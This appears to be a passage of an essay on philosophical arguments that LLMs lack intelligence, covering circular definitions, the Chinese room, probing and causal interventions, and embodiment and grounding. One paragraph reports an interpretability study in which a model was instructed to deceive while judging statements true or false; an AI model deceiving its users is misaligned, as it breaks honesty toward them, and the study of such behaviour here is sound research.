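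Structural definitions also need care. Cappelen and Dever argue that looking inside a network doesn't by itself settle what it represents. Researchers may find a unit that responds most strongly to images that look to us like a dog's snout, and label it a snout detector, but the label comes from the researchers. If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, nobody would conclude that the person was thinking about Argentina. A researcher who names a structure after the ability they hope to find makes the definition circular again. Causal interventions offer some protection, because they let researchers test the label. If the unit does detect snouts, switching it off should make the network miss snouts but not ears, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

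Some critics give neither kind of definition. Gilestro reconstructs an argument by the philosopher Luciano Floridi as follows: intelligence requires working with meanings; LLMs work "on the formal structure, and not on the meaning of the texts they process"; so LLMs lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour. Gilestro calls this tautological, because once someone accepts the two premises, no observation of an LLM can affect the conclusion. But the same is true of any valid argument. His better complaint, about the second premise, is that Floridi never says what observation would show that a system was working with meanings. Gilestro adds that he would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a supporter did say.

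Cappelen and Dever discuss an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that avoids this problem. Butlin and Viebahn hold that LLMs cannot make assertions, because a speaker who asserts something must be open to sanctions for breaking the rules of asserting. They argue that a sanction must be bad for whoever receives it, and that nothing is bad for an LLM because it has no interests. Being open to sanctions is defined separately from asserting, and we can decide whether a model has interests without counting its false statements. Cappelen and Dever therefore have to answer the argument in other ways, such as by denying that assertion requires sanctions.

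### A test in four steps

Anyone can check a lack argument for these faults as follows:

1. Replace X by its definition wherever it appears, and read the argument again.
2. Ask for a measure of X other than the score on the disputed task.
3. Describe a system that has X but is not intelligent, and one that is intelligent but lacks X.
4. Fix in advance what would count as having X.

The replacement often shows that the critic has not decided what X means. Cappelen and Dever examine the claim that ChatGPT can't use language properly because it has no concept of truth. Many philosophers hold a deflationary theory, on which having the concept takes little more than recognising that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and ChatGPT can do that. If the critic means a richer concept, they need to say which one, and then ask whether everyone who speaks a language has it.

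Millière and Buckner list several kinds of evidence besides behaviour that could be used for the separate measure, including a model's architecture, training objective, size and training data. They think these general facts are often not enough, and that settling many disputes depends on experiments that identify what a trained network represents and intervene on it.

To check whether X and intelligence are different things, a critic can try to describe two imaginary systems, one that is intelligent but lacks X and one that has X but isn't intelligent. A critic who thinks X is necessary for intelligence will say the first system could not exist, but should still be able to describe it and say what would go wrong. A critic who can't describe either system is probably using X as another name for intelligence.

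A central demand in Gilestro's paper is that sceptics commit to their criteria before the results arrive. He asks them to imagine that LLMs keep improving for years at everything researchers measure, and to say at what point they would concede that this was no longer mimicry. Their criterion must be testable, and it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

Gilestro proposes seven tests in two groups. He thinks an argument should be rejected if no evidence would change the critic's mind, if the missing quality is unobservable, or if the conclusion follows simply from what the system is. The other four tests cover warning signs that matter when they occur together. The critic may use a stricter standard for machines than for people, drop a criterion once a system meets it, object to how a system works when it performs well, or treat learning from data as disqualifying.

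Someone who applied the test about what the system is too loosely could reject good arguments. "This calculator cannot learn, because it has no memory that it can change" is a good argument, even though it draws a conclusion from how the calculator is built. Gilestro objects to verdicts that no evidence could change, and anyone could refute the claim about the calculator by opening it and finding such a memory.

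### "Genuine understanding" and the Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers lack genuine understanding is Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the characters it lists in response. The answers are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote them, but Searle does not understand a word. He argues that a computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rules, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

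Searle uses "understanding" to mean knowing what the symbols mean, as he knows what English words mean when he reads them. It can't mean giving sensible answers, because then the room would understand by definition. He argues that a system can match shapes perfectly without knowing what any of them mean. That may be false, but it isn't circular. Hussain and colleagues exempt Searle from their criticism because he says what he thinks is missing.

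Understanding is hard to measure separately from intelligence. Searle's Chinese room is designed to answer exactly as a Chinese speaker would, so questions from outside can't distinguish the two. Only Searle knows, from his own experience, that he doesn't understand Chinese. Critics would not trust an LLM's report about its own understanding, so they tend to judge its understanding by whether its answers are right.

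To see why that doesn't work, suppose 100 AI systems take a test on short stories, and an examiner records each one that passes as having genuine understanding.

| Invented results, with understanding scored by the test itself | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as understanding | 60 | 0 |
| Recorded as not understanding | 0 | 40 |

The examiner's method guaranteed a perfect correlation between understanding and success. No system passes without understanding, as we would expect if understanding were necessary, but the table would have the same two zeros whatever the systems were like. A second examiner ignores the test scores and uses a probe to check whether each system keeps an internal record of what each character in the story knows.

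| Invented results, with the feature measured separately | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the internal record | 45 | 10 |
| Lacks the internal record | 15 | 30 |

Now 82% of the systems with the record pass, against 33% of those without it. The correlation has dropped from 1 to about 0.49, but it is now informative. The record is not sufficient for passing, since 10 systems had it and failed. Unless the probe missed some records, it is not necessary either, since 15 systems passed without it.

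Gilestro uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, to explain what is wrong with a property that nobody can measure. Call the property E and the evidence D. In terms of odds, the rule is:

P(E | D) / P(¬E | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | ¬E)] × [P(E) / P(¬E)]

If E makes no difference to anything observable, the evidence is equally likely with or without it, so the fraction in the first square brackets is 1 and the odds never change. Someone who begins 10% confident that LLMs have E will still be 10% confident after a million tests. E may be real, but a critic who relies on such a property can't use an LLM's mistakes as evidence that the LLM lacks it.

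The room is an example of the second system that the third step asks for, one that performs intelligently but lacks X. If intelligence is the ability to do intellectual work, then a room that answers every question as well as an expert shows that intelligence does not require understanding, rather than that machines lack intelligence. A critic who uses the room to argue that machines lack intelligence can respond by making understanding part of the definition of intelligence, which needs a defence, or by predicting that any system we could really build without understanding would fail at something, which can be tested.

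Many philosophers deny that the room lacks understanding. They say Searle is only one part of it, and understanding may belong to the whole system, including the rulebook. Gilestro thinks this largely answers the argument, since no single neuron understands anything either. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His opponents can reply that his head would now contain a second system that does understand it. Both sides rely on intuitions about a feat of memory far beyond any human, and it is hard to see why we should trust either.

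Cappelen and Dever would rather ignore Searle's thought experiment. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT, knowing that it is not a living thing, and have found that it understands their questions. They think this counts for far more than a few theorists' reactions to a strange story. But Searle's point was that people outside the room could not tell whether there was real understanding inside, so adding more people outside does not help. Cappelen and Dever's stronger point is that LLMs can do many things that are not in the story, such as coding and data analysis, so it is unclear how much we can learn about them from our reaction to the room.

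The last step is to say what would count as understanding. A critic could say in advance that a system understands a story if it can correct a false summary, work out what would have happened if one event had been different, and still do both when someone rewords the questions. Searle would not have accepted any such list, because he thought brains produce understanding through their biology and only a machine with the same causal powers could have it. That is the start of a structural definition, but he did not say which powers matter, so nobody can check whether a machine has them or whether understanding depends on them.

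### What the charge of circularity leaves open

Concepts defined by their effects can be useful for a while. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, but biologists did not establish that genes consist of DNA until the 1940s and 1950s. Until then, "gene" was a placeholder for whatever produced certain patterns of inheritance. Gilestro counts genes among the unobservable things science may legitimately use, because they had consequences beyond the fact they were meant to explain. A biologist who inferred a gene from one generation of pea plants could predict the proportions of tall and short plants in the next.

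"Understanding" may be a placeholder of the same kind. If it is, the abilities we credit to it should tend to occur together. A person who understands a proof can usually find the error in a faulty version and apply the idea to a new problem. If LLMs could recite proofs but did no better than chance at finding the errors and applying the ideas, a critic would have good evidence that they lacked something people have, without yet knowing what it was. Even the dormitive virtue explanation has some content, since it implies that something in the opium causes sleep, not the patient's expectations.

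It can be reasonable for a conclusion to depend on a definition if there are good reasons for the definition. Zoologists exclude whales from the fish by definition because whales share ancestry, lungs and milk with other mammals, and knowing that an animal is a mammal lets us infer much else about it. A critic who makes understanding part of intelligence could similarly defend the choice by showing that systems with and without understanding differ in many other ways.

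A circular argument can still have a true conclusion, such as that tea does not put people to sleep. LLMs might lack human-level intelligence even if every published argument that they lack it were circular.

Defenders of machine intelligence make the same mistakes. Saying that a model solves hard problems because it is intelligent, or because reasoning "emerged" during training, is as circular as the claim by Molière's doctor that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Chen and colleagues define a world model by what a system can predict, so a defender who adopts that definition can't use the world model to explain the predictions.

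Gilestro's own definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals flexibly across many environments, raises a similar worry. He describes it as what is left of a definition after removing every part that nothing a system does could falsify. But Block and others think intelligence depends partly on the process behind the behaviour, and Gilestro's method rules out much of that view before the debate begins. However, he says he is asking rivals to specify their concept, not declaring his own the winner, and he allows evidence about a system's inner workings to count.

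Cappelen and Dever also use a riskier strategy, which they call bootstrapping. Suppose we have good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and a sceptic objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If the sceptic has little evidence for this, we may reasonably conclude that Smith does own one. Likewise, they say, we can see that the LLM Claude answers questions, and if answering questions requires understanding, we should conclude that Claude understands. This reasoning is sound when the evidence for the starting point is strong and independent. A critic will say that we see Claude producing text, and that it is disputed whether this counts as answering in a sense that requires understanding. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter defending such observations, and they admit to being far more confident of them than of any of their philosophical arguments. A reader who doesn't share that confidence has no reason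 to accept the conclusions they draw from these observations.

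## Checking whether the feature is necessary and whether the system lacks it

Once X has its own definition, the critic must still defend two premises: that intelligence requires X and that the system lacks it. Different evidence is relevant to each.

### Three meanings of "requires"

"Intelligence requires X" may be any of three claims:

- *Conceptual:* nobody can coherently describe an intelligence without X.
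- *Natural:* the description makes sense, but the laws of nature or the mathematics of computation rule such a thing out.
- *Practical:* it could exist, but nobody can build it with present methods.

If X is a conceptual requirement, it is also a natural requirement, and any natural requirement is also a practical one. A working machine that was intelligent without X would therefore refute all three claims, while an imaginary one can refute only the conceptual claim.

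To argue that thinking doesn't require senses, Chalmers describes a thinker with no senses or body that can still reason about mathematics and its own existence. If the description is coherent, senses are not a conceptual requirement for thought. But coherence is hard to judge, because someone may think they can imagine a largest prime number until they see the proof that there isn't one. We also learn little from a coherent description about what could exist. Block's lookup table, for example, is easy to describe but far too large to build.

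Theorems can help test whether a feature is necessary. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite a result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal about transformers that must answer without writing anything first. If a standard but unproven assumption in the theory of computation holds, such a network cannot solve many problems that need a long series of steps, because it has a fixed number of layers. For example, if it has to follow a ball under one of five cups through a list of swaps, any given network will fail when the list is long enough. Each token the model writes before answering gives it another pass through its layers, which extends what it can compute. So some problems require more steps than a single pass allows, but it doesn't follow that the extra steps must happen inside the network, or that the problems people solve are long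 enough for the limit to matter.

The best evidence on the practical claim comes from systems that differ only in whether they have X, or in how much of it they have. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can repeat a block of processing many times before it chooses a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The network's connections stayed the same, so the extra processing made the difference. But this was a single model that its developers had trained to use repetition, and one with more layers might not need it. Practical requirements can also disappear when methods change.

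A person or animal that is intelligent without X refutes both the conceptual and the natural claim, and we don't need a theory of intelligence to see this. The individual must lack X entirely, though, and the Hawking example was weak because he only had less of it than usual. Such a case also leaves the practical claim open, since intelligence without X may have evolved in a way that engineers have not found. A case of X without intelligence shows only that X is not sufficient.

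### Many species, one family tree

A critic may point out that every intelligent being we know of has X. This would be strong evidence that intelligence requires X if those beings had acquired it independently, but often they inherited it from a common ancestor.

Suppose that if X were not necessary, an intelligent lineage would still have it half the time. If ten unrelated intelligent lineages all had X, that would be 1,024 times (2¹⁰) as likely if X were necessary as if it were not. If all ten had inherited X from one ancestor and none had lost it, the result would be only twice as likely, because the ten lineages would count as one case.

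*Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues that heads, for example, arose once, in a species that lived six or seven hundred million years ago, and that all later heads descend from that one. The paper disputes the idea that evolution elsewhere in the universe would tend towards human-like intelligence, on the grounds that parallel trends among Earth's animals reflect billions of years of shared history and so can't be extended to life without that history. The same reasoning applies to machines, which share none of that ancestry. The paper concedes that the first heads may have prevented others from evolving.

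Every intelligent animal also uses nearly the same genetic code, but nobody concludes that thinking requires that code. *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (2015) recounts that Francis Crick took the code's universality as strong evidence that all life has a common ancestor. A critic therefore needs some reason to think that X helps produce intelligence, and isn't just something intelligent animals share because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

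Separate evolution can give a reason to think a feature is necessary. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), tool use occurs in crows and in mammals other than primates. If birds and primates each evolved some brain feature separately, and tool use appeared along with it both times, there are two cases linking the feature to tool use instead of one. This kind of evidence can't show whether anything their common ancestor already had, such as a body or neurons, is necessary.

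### Acquiring intelligence and keeping it

A feature may be necessary for becoming intelligent but not for staying intelligent, just as builders need a wooden frame to put up a stone arch but the finished arch stands without it. Cappelen and Dever make this point about Bender and Koller's claim that learning a language relies on noticing what other people are attending to. People may normally learn that way, but it doesn't follow that anyone who already has a language needs the same ability, or that nothing could acquire a language in another way.

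The difference matters more for machines than for people, because developers can copy a trained network. Even if a network could learn about space only by controlling a robot, its copies would know about space without ever having controlled one. A critic who relies on evidence about how children learn must say whether the conclusion is about learning an ability or about having it afterwards.

Using an ability can have requirements of its own. A student may know how to do long division but still need pen and paper to do it. Taking the paper away stops the student from dividing but doesn't remove the knowledge.

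### Arguments from training history

Some critics say that LLMs lack a certain kind of history. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no communicative intent lies behind an LLM's text, partly because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives two replies. The first is that an LLM may well have learned to represent what people intend, since developers train it on human writing and then on estimates of which answers people prefer. The second is that we are "rarely in a position to say confidently what is necessary for what", because cognitive science is still young. The second reply is a good reason to be less sure that such a history is necessary, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong. The same uncertainty also means we don't know whether LLMs have everything that understanding requires.

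Other critics, like Vannacci, say that training already explains an LLM's behaviour, so a mental explanation is unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the critic's is better. Often they don't compete. For example, predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a small exercise in logic, and a network might learn some logic by practising it. The training explanation also isn't clearly better, since it would fit almost anything an LLM did. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument is stronger against an LLM's reports of conscious experience, since the training data contain many such reports by people.

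### Which system lacks the feature

Chalmers distinguishes plain LLMs from what he calls LLM+ systems, which have additions such as senses, tools or a body. He thought the case against consciousness was much stronger for the plain models of his day than for future LLM+ systems. Both critics and defenders of AI intelligence need to make the same distinction between the base model and the deployed system. If a product gets a long sum right by running a program, that is no evidence that the network can add.

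Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over whether LLMs can reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that LLMs could match or beat the average person at puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver has to change another string in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave LLMs similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, found that performance fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting through the alphabet, which LLMs do badly unless they can run code. If so, the models failed because they lacked a way to count, not because they couldn't see analogies, and a tester can check this by letting them run code.

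### Failure and incapacity

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance from competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material can fail a test because she is anxious, and one who doesn't know it can pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study LLMs use the distinction to explain away successes but rarely to excuse failures.

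A test may require a skill irrelevant to the ability it is meant to measure. One can test whether a model follows English grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking which one it treats as more probable. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Asking the question tests whether the model can discuss grammar as well as follow it.

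Test conditions can also favour one side. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

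Sometimes a network has learned how to solve a problem but still gets answers wrong because something else inside it interferes. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on clock-style addition, in which the count returns to zero after a fixed number. The network developed a general method, but the answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed them.

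Animal researchers know this difficulty well. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of dogs that did badly on a test of whether they could keep track of a hidden reward. The experimenter moved the reward in a container and then showed the dog that the container was empty. The dogs were following the container, and later tests of other kinds suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

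An appeal to "ideal conditions" can excuse any failure, so anyone who defends a system this way should have to name the obstacle, remove it, and show that performance improves, as Lampinen did. It isn't enough to say that the prompt must have been wrong.

Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a system can be competent even if it uses an unfamiliar method. If a network learns to add in a way no human does, and its method works on sums it has never seen, then it can add. A table of memorised sums would not count, because it fails on anything new. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since those are the clearest examples we have, but they treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements.

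Cappelen and Dever take this further with an imaginary mathematician who proves theorems by watching his audience. He draws part of a line, sees faces light up, and carries on. Cappelen and Dever think that at some point he is a mathematician, although he works rather like Clever Hans. This example is less convincing than the unfamiliar addition method. He would presumably be stuck if the audience left the room, which suggests that much of the ability belonged to the audience.

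### Fragile behaviour

If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that she memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reconstruct a common argument against LLMs that uses similar reasoning. A system with a general ability should succeed at all the tasks for which that ability is enough. The LLM fails at some of them, so we should be less confident that it has the ability, even where it succeeds.

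Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be good evidence that a system lacks an ability, but they think critics draw too much from isolated ones. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son"; the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. LLMs still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. People make similar slips. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues add that human abilities come with human quirks, and that a critic has to decide which quirks are part of the ability before treating a different pattern of errors as proof that the ability is absent.

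In defending their charge of a performance–existence fallacy, Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that LLMs lack minds because they fail too often, too wildly or at tasks that are too easy. They mainly answer that any standard for having a mind must be one that people meet, including eight-year-olds, who contradict themselves and make things up but plainly have minds. In one study they cite, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. They suspect that people would also do worse at the second task, because most people have little reason to remember anything else about the parent.

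Cappelen and Dever are right that such failures do not show the absence of a mind. But an eight-year-old does not have the abilities of an educated adult, and many of the lack arguments are meant to show only that AI has not reached the adult's level. A system that regularly failed at planning tasks most adults find easy would fall short of human level in planning, whatever else it had. Cappelen and Dever accept that poor enough performance can rule out an ability. A runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes, for example, is not of Olympic standard.

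Success on a test can also mislead. Voudouris and colleagues describe image-recognition networks that could match or beat people at naming objects, but whose accuracy collapsed when researchers changed the pictures in ways no person would notice. An ordinary test could not reveal that the networks relied mostly on textures and other surface patterns that happened to go with the right labels.

A model may also have seen the test in training. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check, and researchers usually respond by writing new questions. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a new question may be an old one with the names changed. In the standard test of whether someone understands false beliefs, one character moves an object while another is away. To test a model that has read hundreds of these stories, researchers may need a quite different situation,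 not just different characters. People also do better on familiar kinds of problem, so a fair comparison has to account for their practice too.

### Reading a network and changing it

Looking inside a network can help distinguish a real ability from a shortcut. Researchers usually start with a probe. They run many sentences through the network and record the activity in one layer, which is a list of numbers for each word. They then train the probe, a much simpler program, to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether the word is a noun. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the layer carries information about that property.

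*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains one problem with probes, which is that a powerful probe may have learned the answers itself instead of finding them in the network. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. If a probe scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, we could conclude little about the network from its success. Belinkov reports that the gap between the two scores tends to be larger for simple probes than for complex ones.

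The other problem is that the network may not use what the probe finds. You can estimate a car's speed from the sound of its engine, but the sound doesn't drive the wheels. Belinkov and two colleagues showed that this can happen in networks by training models on data in which some property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still read the property.

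Causal interventions test whether the network uses the information. In the car, this would mean muffling the engine to see whether the car slows down. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how a model settles on which language to write in, sets out a common method. Researchers find a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to the feature, and remove it:

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

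Here h is the list of numbers, μ is its average, d is the direction (with length 1), and h′ is the result. If h is (5, 3), μ is (1, 1) and d is (1, 0), then h′ is (1, 3). The first number is now its average, and the second has not changed. Researchers can also add to the activity along d, which is called steering, to see whether behaviour shifts as predicted. As a control, they make a change of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance might affect behaviour.

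Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Decodability is Not Causality* on a model with nine billion adjustable numbers. The model was instructed to deceive while judging statements true or false, and a probe could read truth from its activity. They split that activity into thousands of small features and removed 16 at a time. Removing features that both mattered to the probe and strongly affected the model's answer reversed 13% of the answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested on the rest, using a somewhat larger set, the gap was smaller, about 12% against 8.5%. The features the probe read and those the model used therefore overlapped only partly. This is a preprint about one model and one probe.

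*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a starker case. A version of Google's Gemma model carried readable information about whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, a distinction known to affect how much risk people take. Steering the model along the direction that represented this information did not reliably change its risky choices, and steering it the opposite way did not reverse them.

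A defender who finds X with a probe has not shown that X affects what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still cautions researchers about what they can conclude from the presence of information alone. A critic whose probe finds nothing has not shown that X is absent either, because the probe may be too simple or may be reading the wrong layer. If researchers remove X and the network carries on as before, it may hold a second copy. Even when an intervention shows that a feature matters, it does not show how the network processes that feature, as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes.

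### Combining several weak arguments

A critic may admit that no single requirement is certain and still think that together they make a strong case. Chalmers made a rough estimate of this kind about consciousness, not intelligence, so I use it only to illustrate how several weak arguments that a system lacks a required feature combine.

He suggested that it would be reasonable to give each of his six candidates at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. Each then has a two-in-three chance of not being necessary. If the six are independent, the chance that none of them is necessary is

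(2/3)⁶ = 64/729 ≈ 9%

A system that lacks all six features can be conscious only if none of them is necessary, so its chance of being conscious is at most 9%. Together, the six arguments make a strong case that the system is not conscious, even though each would probably fail on its own.

The result depends heavily on whether the six factors are independent. If either all of them are necessary or none is, the chance that none is necessary is 2/3. Chalmers said that the factors were not independent, which would raise the figure calculated by assuming independence somewhat, and that requirements missing from his list might lower it. His final estimate was somewhere under 10%, and he warned against taking the numbers seriously. If two theories each name a different requirement and at most one theory is right, the chance that neither requirement holds is 1/3, compared with 4/9 if they were independent.

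The one-in-three chance assigned to each candidate matters just as much. If that chance is one in ten, the probability that none of six independent candidates is necessary rises to about 53%. Chalmers supported some of his figures with a survey in which roughly half of consciousness researchers accepted the corresponding theories or found them promising. Because those theories are about consciousness, the survey is no reason to give the same candidates a one-in-three chance of being necessary for proving theorems or planning a project.

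The calculation also assumes that the system certainly lacks every candidate. If it has three of the six, only the other three count against it, and the figure for independent candidates becomes (2/3)³, or about 30%. A critic can lower the figure again by dividing one requirement into several, such as by listing hands, eyes and movement instead of a body. But if one of those is necessary, the others probably are too, so multiplying them as if they were independent would count the same doubt three times.

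## Embodiment and sensory grounding

Critics who say that LLMs cannot be intelligent because they have no bodies may mean any of four things:

- *A living body.* Intelligence needs an organism that has to keep itself alive.
- *A physical body.* It needs a body that senses and acts in the physical world, but the body may be a machine.
- *Perception and action.* It needs to sense its surroundings and act on them, but the surroundings may be simulated.
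- *Grounded symbols.* Its words or other symbols need some connection to the things they stand for, and nothing more.

The list runs from the most to the least demanding requirement. An argument that symbols need a connection to things supports only the last claim, yet critics often conclude from it that a machine needs a body. This mistake is easy to make because people use the word "embodiment" in different senses. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, apply it to agents that sense and act in a physical or virtual environment. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, use it to mean presence in the physical world. A program that learns to walk in a simulated landscape is embodied by the first definition but not by the second, so Tan and Jaiswal could agree with Ma and Narayanan on every fact about it, despite their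 papers' opposite titles. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) treats embodiment as mainly acting in a situation. On that view, even a coding agent that edits a file, runs it and reads the error message might qualify.

### Which versions are circular

Suppose a critic says that an LLM can't understand the word "hot" because it has no body. An engineer then connects the LLM to a robot with a heat sensor and an arm that pulls away from a stove. If the critic replies that this isn't the kind of body that gives words genuine meaning, the requirement has become circular, because we can't tell whether a body is of that kind without first deciding whether the robot understands. A requirement for sensors and motors avoids this problem, because anyone can check whether a machine has them without asking whether it is intelligent.

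The requirement of "a living body" passes too. Critics usually say that life matters because only something that must keep itself alive has goals of its own. This is a claim about agency more than about bodies. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that an AI could in principle be given an equally hard goal in a digital environment.

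Defining "grounding" as whatever makes words meaningful is circular. A definition that avoids this is a causal link between the use of a word and the thing it names. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, reject the causal definition. They instead require an agent to have sensory and motor representations that it *treats* as coming from outside and tries to explain with a model of the outside world. A brain in a vat could meet this condition even though it is cut off from the outside world. They say that LLMs, even those that process images, don't meet it because an LLM doesn't treat text as something a person meant to say.

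This version is circular if the only sign of "treating" is that the system thinks. But researchers could test for it independently by probing a network for a record of who wrote a passage and what the writer wanted, then intervening to check that the network uses that record. If the network does use it, that would be evidence against the claim that LLMs lack this feature.

### Words that lead only to other words

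The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990, when many AI programs still worked with explicit symbols. *LLMs and the ZPD* gives the example of a program in which BRICK_2 and BRICK_3 stand for two bricks and ON(BRICK_2, BRICK_3) means that one lies on the other. The program could test the statement and plan a tower, but the connection between BRICK_3 and a brick existed only for the programmer. Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more Chinese words.

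His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A definition connects a symbol only to other symbols.
2. If all of a system's symbols had only such connections, none of them would mean anything to the system.
3. So some symbols must get their meaning in another way.
4. That way is through the senses.
5. So a system that has never had senses has no meaningful symbols.

Harnad thought that only some words need their own sensory link. A system that has learned to recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen a zebra. He suggested that neural networks could learn to recognise such things.

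The fourth step is the hardest to defend. If words can pass on a connection to the world, perhaps a whole vocabulary can get its connections secondhand. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, gives the example of someone who has never met Barack Obama but can think about him, because the name "Obama" reached them through a chain of speakers that began with him. An LLM's training text has the same kind of origin. Chalmers claims only that having no senses wouldn't prevent an LLM from referring to Obama, not that LLMs do refer to him. Harnad could answer that a newspaper reader already has grounded words, such as "man", to help them understand the news, while an LLM starts with none. Ma and Narayanan say the most widely accepted view is that text alone cannot supply meaning, though they also cite several recent papers against it.

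Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with a story in 2020. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks B what to do. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the marks and sounds of language) "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

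According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the octopus's imitation of B fails when a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus cannot observe. But B can't see the bear attacking A either. B can reply better because B has earlier experience with sticks and animals, so the story supports a need for past contact with things, not for a body at the time of answering.

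The octopus story also implies a testable prediction. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies, whereas current chatbots give sensible advice. A defender of the story can reply that these chatbots have read thousands of accounts of animal attacks, while the octopus had only two people's messages. That is a fair reply, but it makes the dispute about how much text is enough, and Bender and Koller had argued that no amount would be.

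### Robots before reasoning

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that move about and sense their surroundings than to get from those animals to language and expert knowledge. He inferred that moving and sensing were the hard part and that reasoning would be fairly simple once they were in place, so AI researchers had been working in the wrong order.

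Brooks built robots out of layers, each connecting sensors to motors without a central model of the world. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The robot used its sensors to locate walls when it needed to. Another robot from his laboratory went around the offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting empty drink cans.

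These robots showed that some useful behaviour needs no detailed internal model. They did not show that reasoning needs a body, and AI later developed in the opposite order from the one Brooks recommended. GPT-4 passed a bar exam in 2023, when no robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Brooks could reply that LLMs learned from people with bodies, and so inherited the results of the evolution that came first. If so, a machine may be able to use those results without repeating the process.

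Tan and Jaiswal claim that general intelligence needs a body and that a body is the most convincing way to show it. In support of the first claim, they observe that a robot able to do whatever people do must understand its own body. They call this argument the clearest but perhaps the least interesting, and it applies only to robots. They also argue that even abstract planning depends on physical facts, since a planner can't choose a route through a building without knowing how high the doorways are and how much weight the floors will bear. But an architect can read both from a drawing, so planners may be able to get the physical information they need without touching anything.

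They add that language gives one interpretation of reality, not reality itself. The description "a person smiling", for example, suggests happiness that the person may not feel. Any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on someone having eaten bananas of that colour. This is true, but that person doesn't have to be the speaker. Most people who know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous, for instance, learned it from others.

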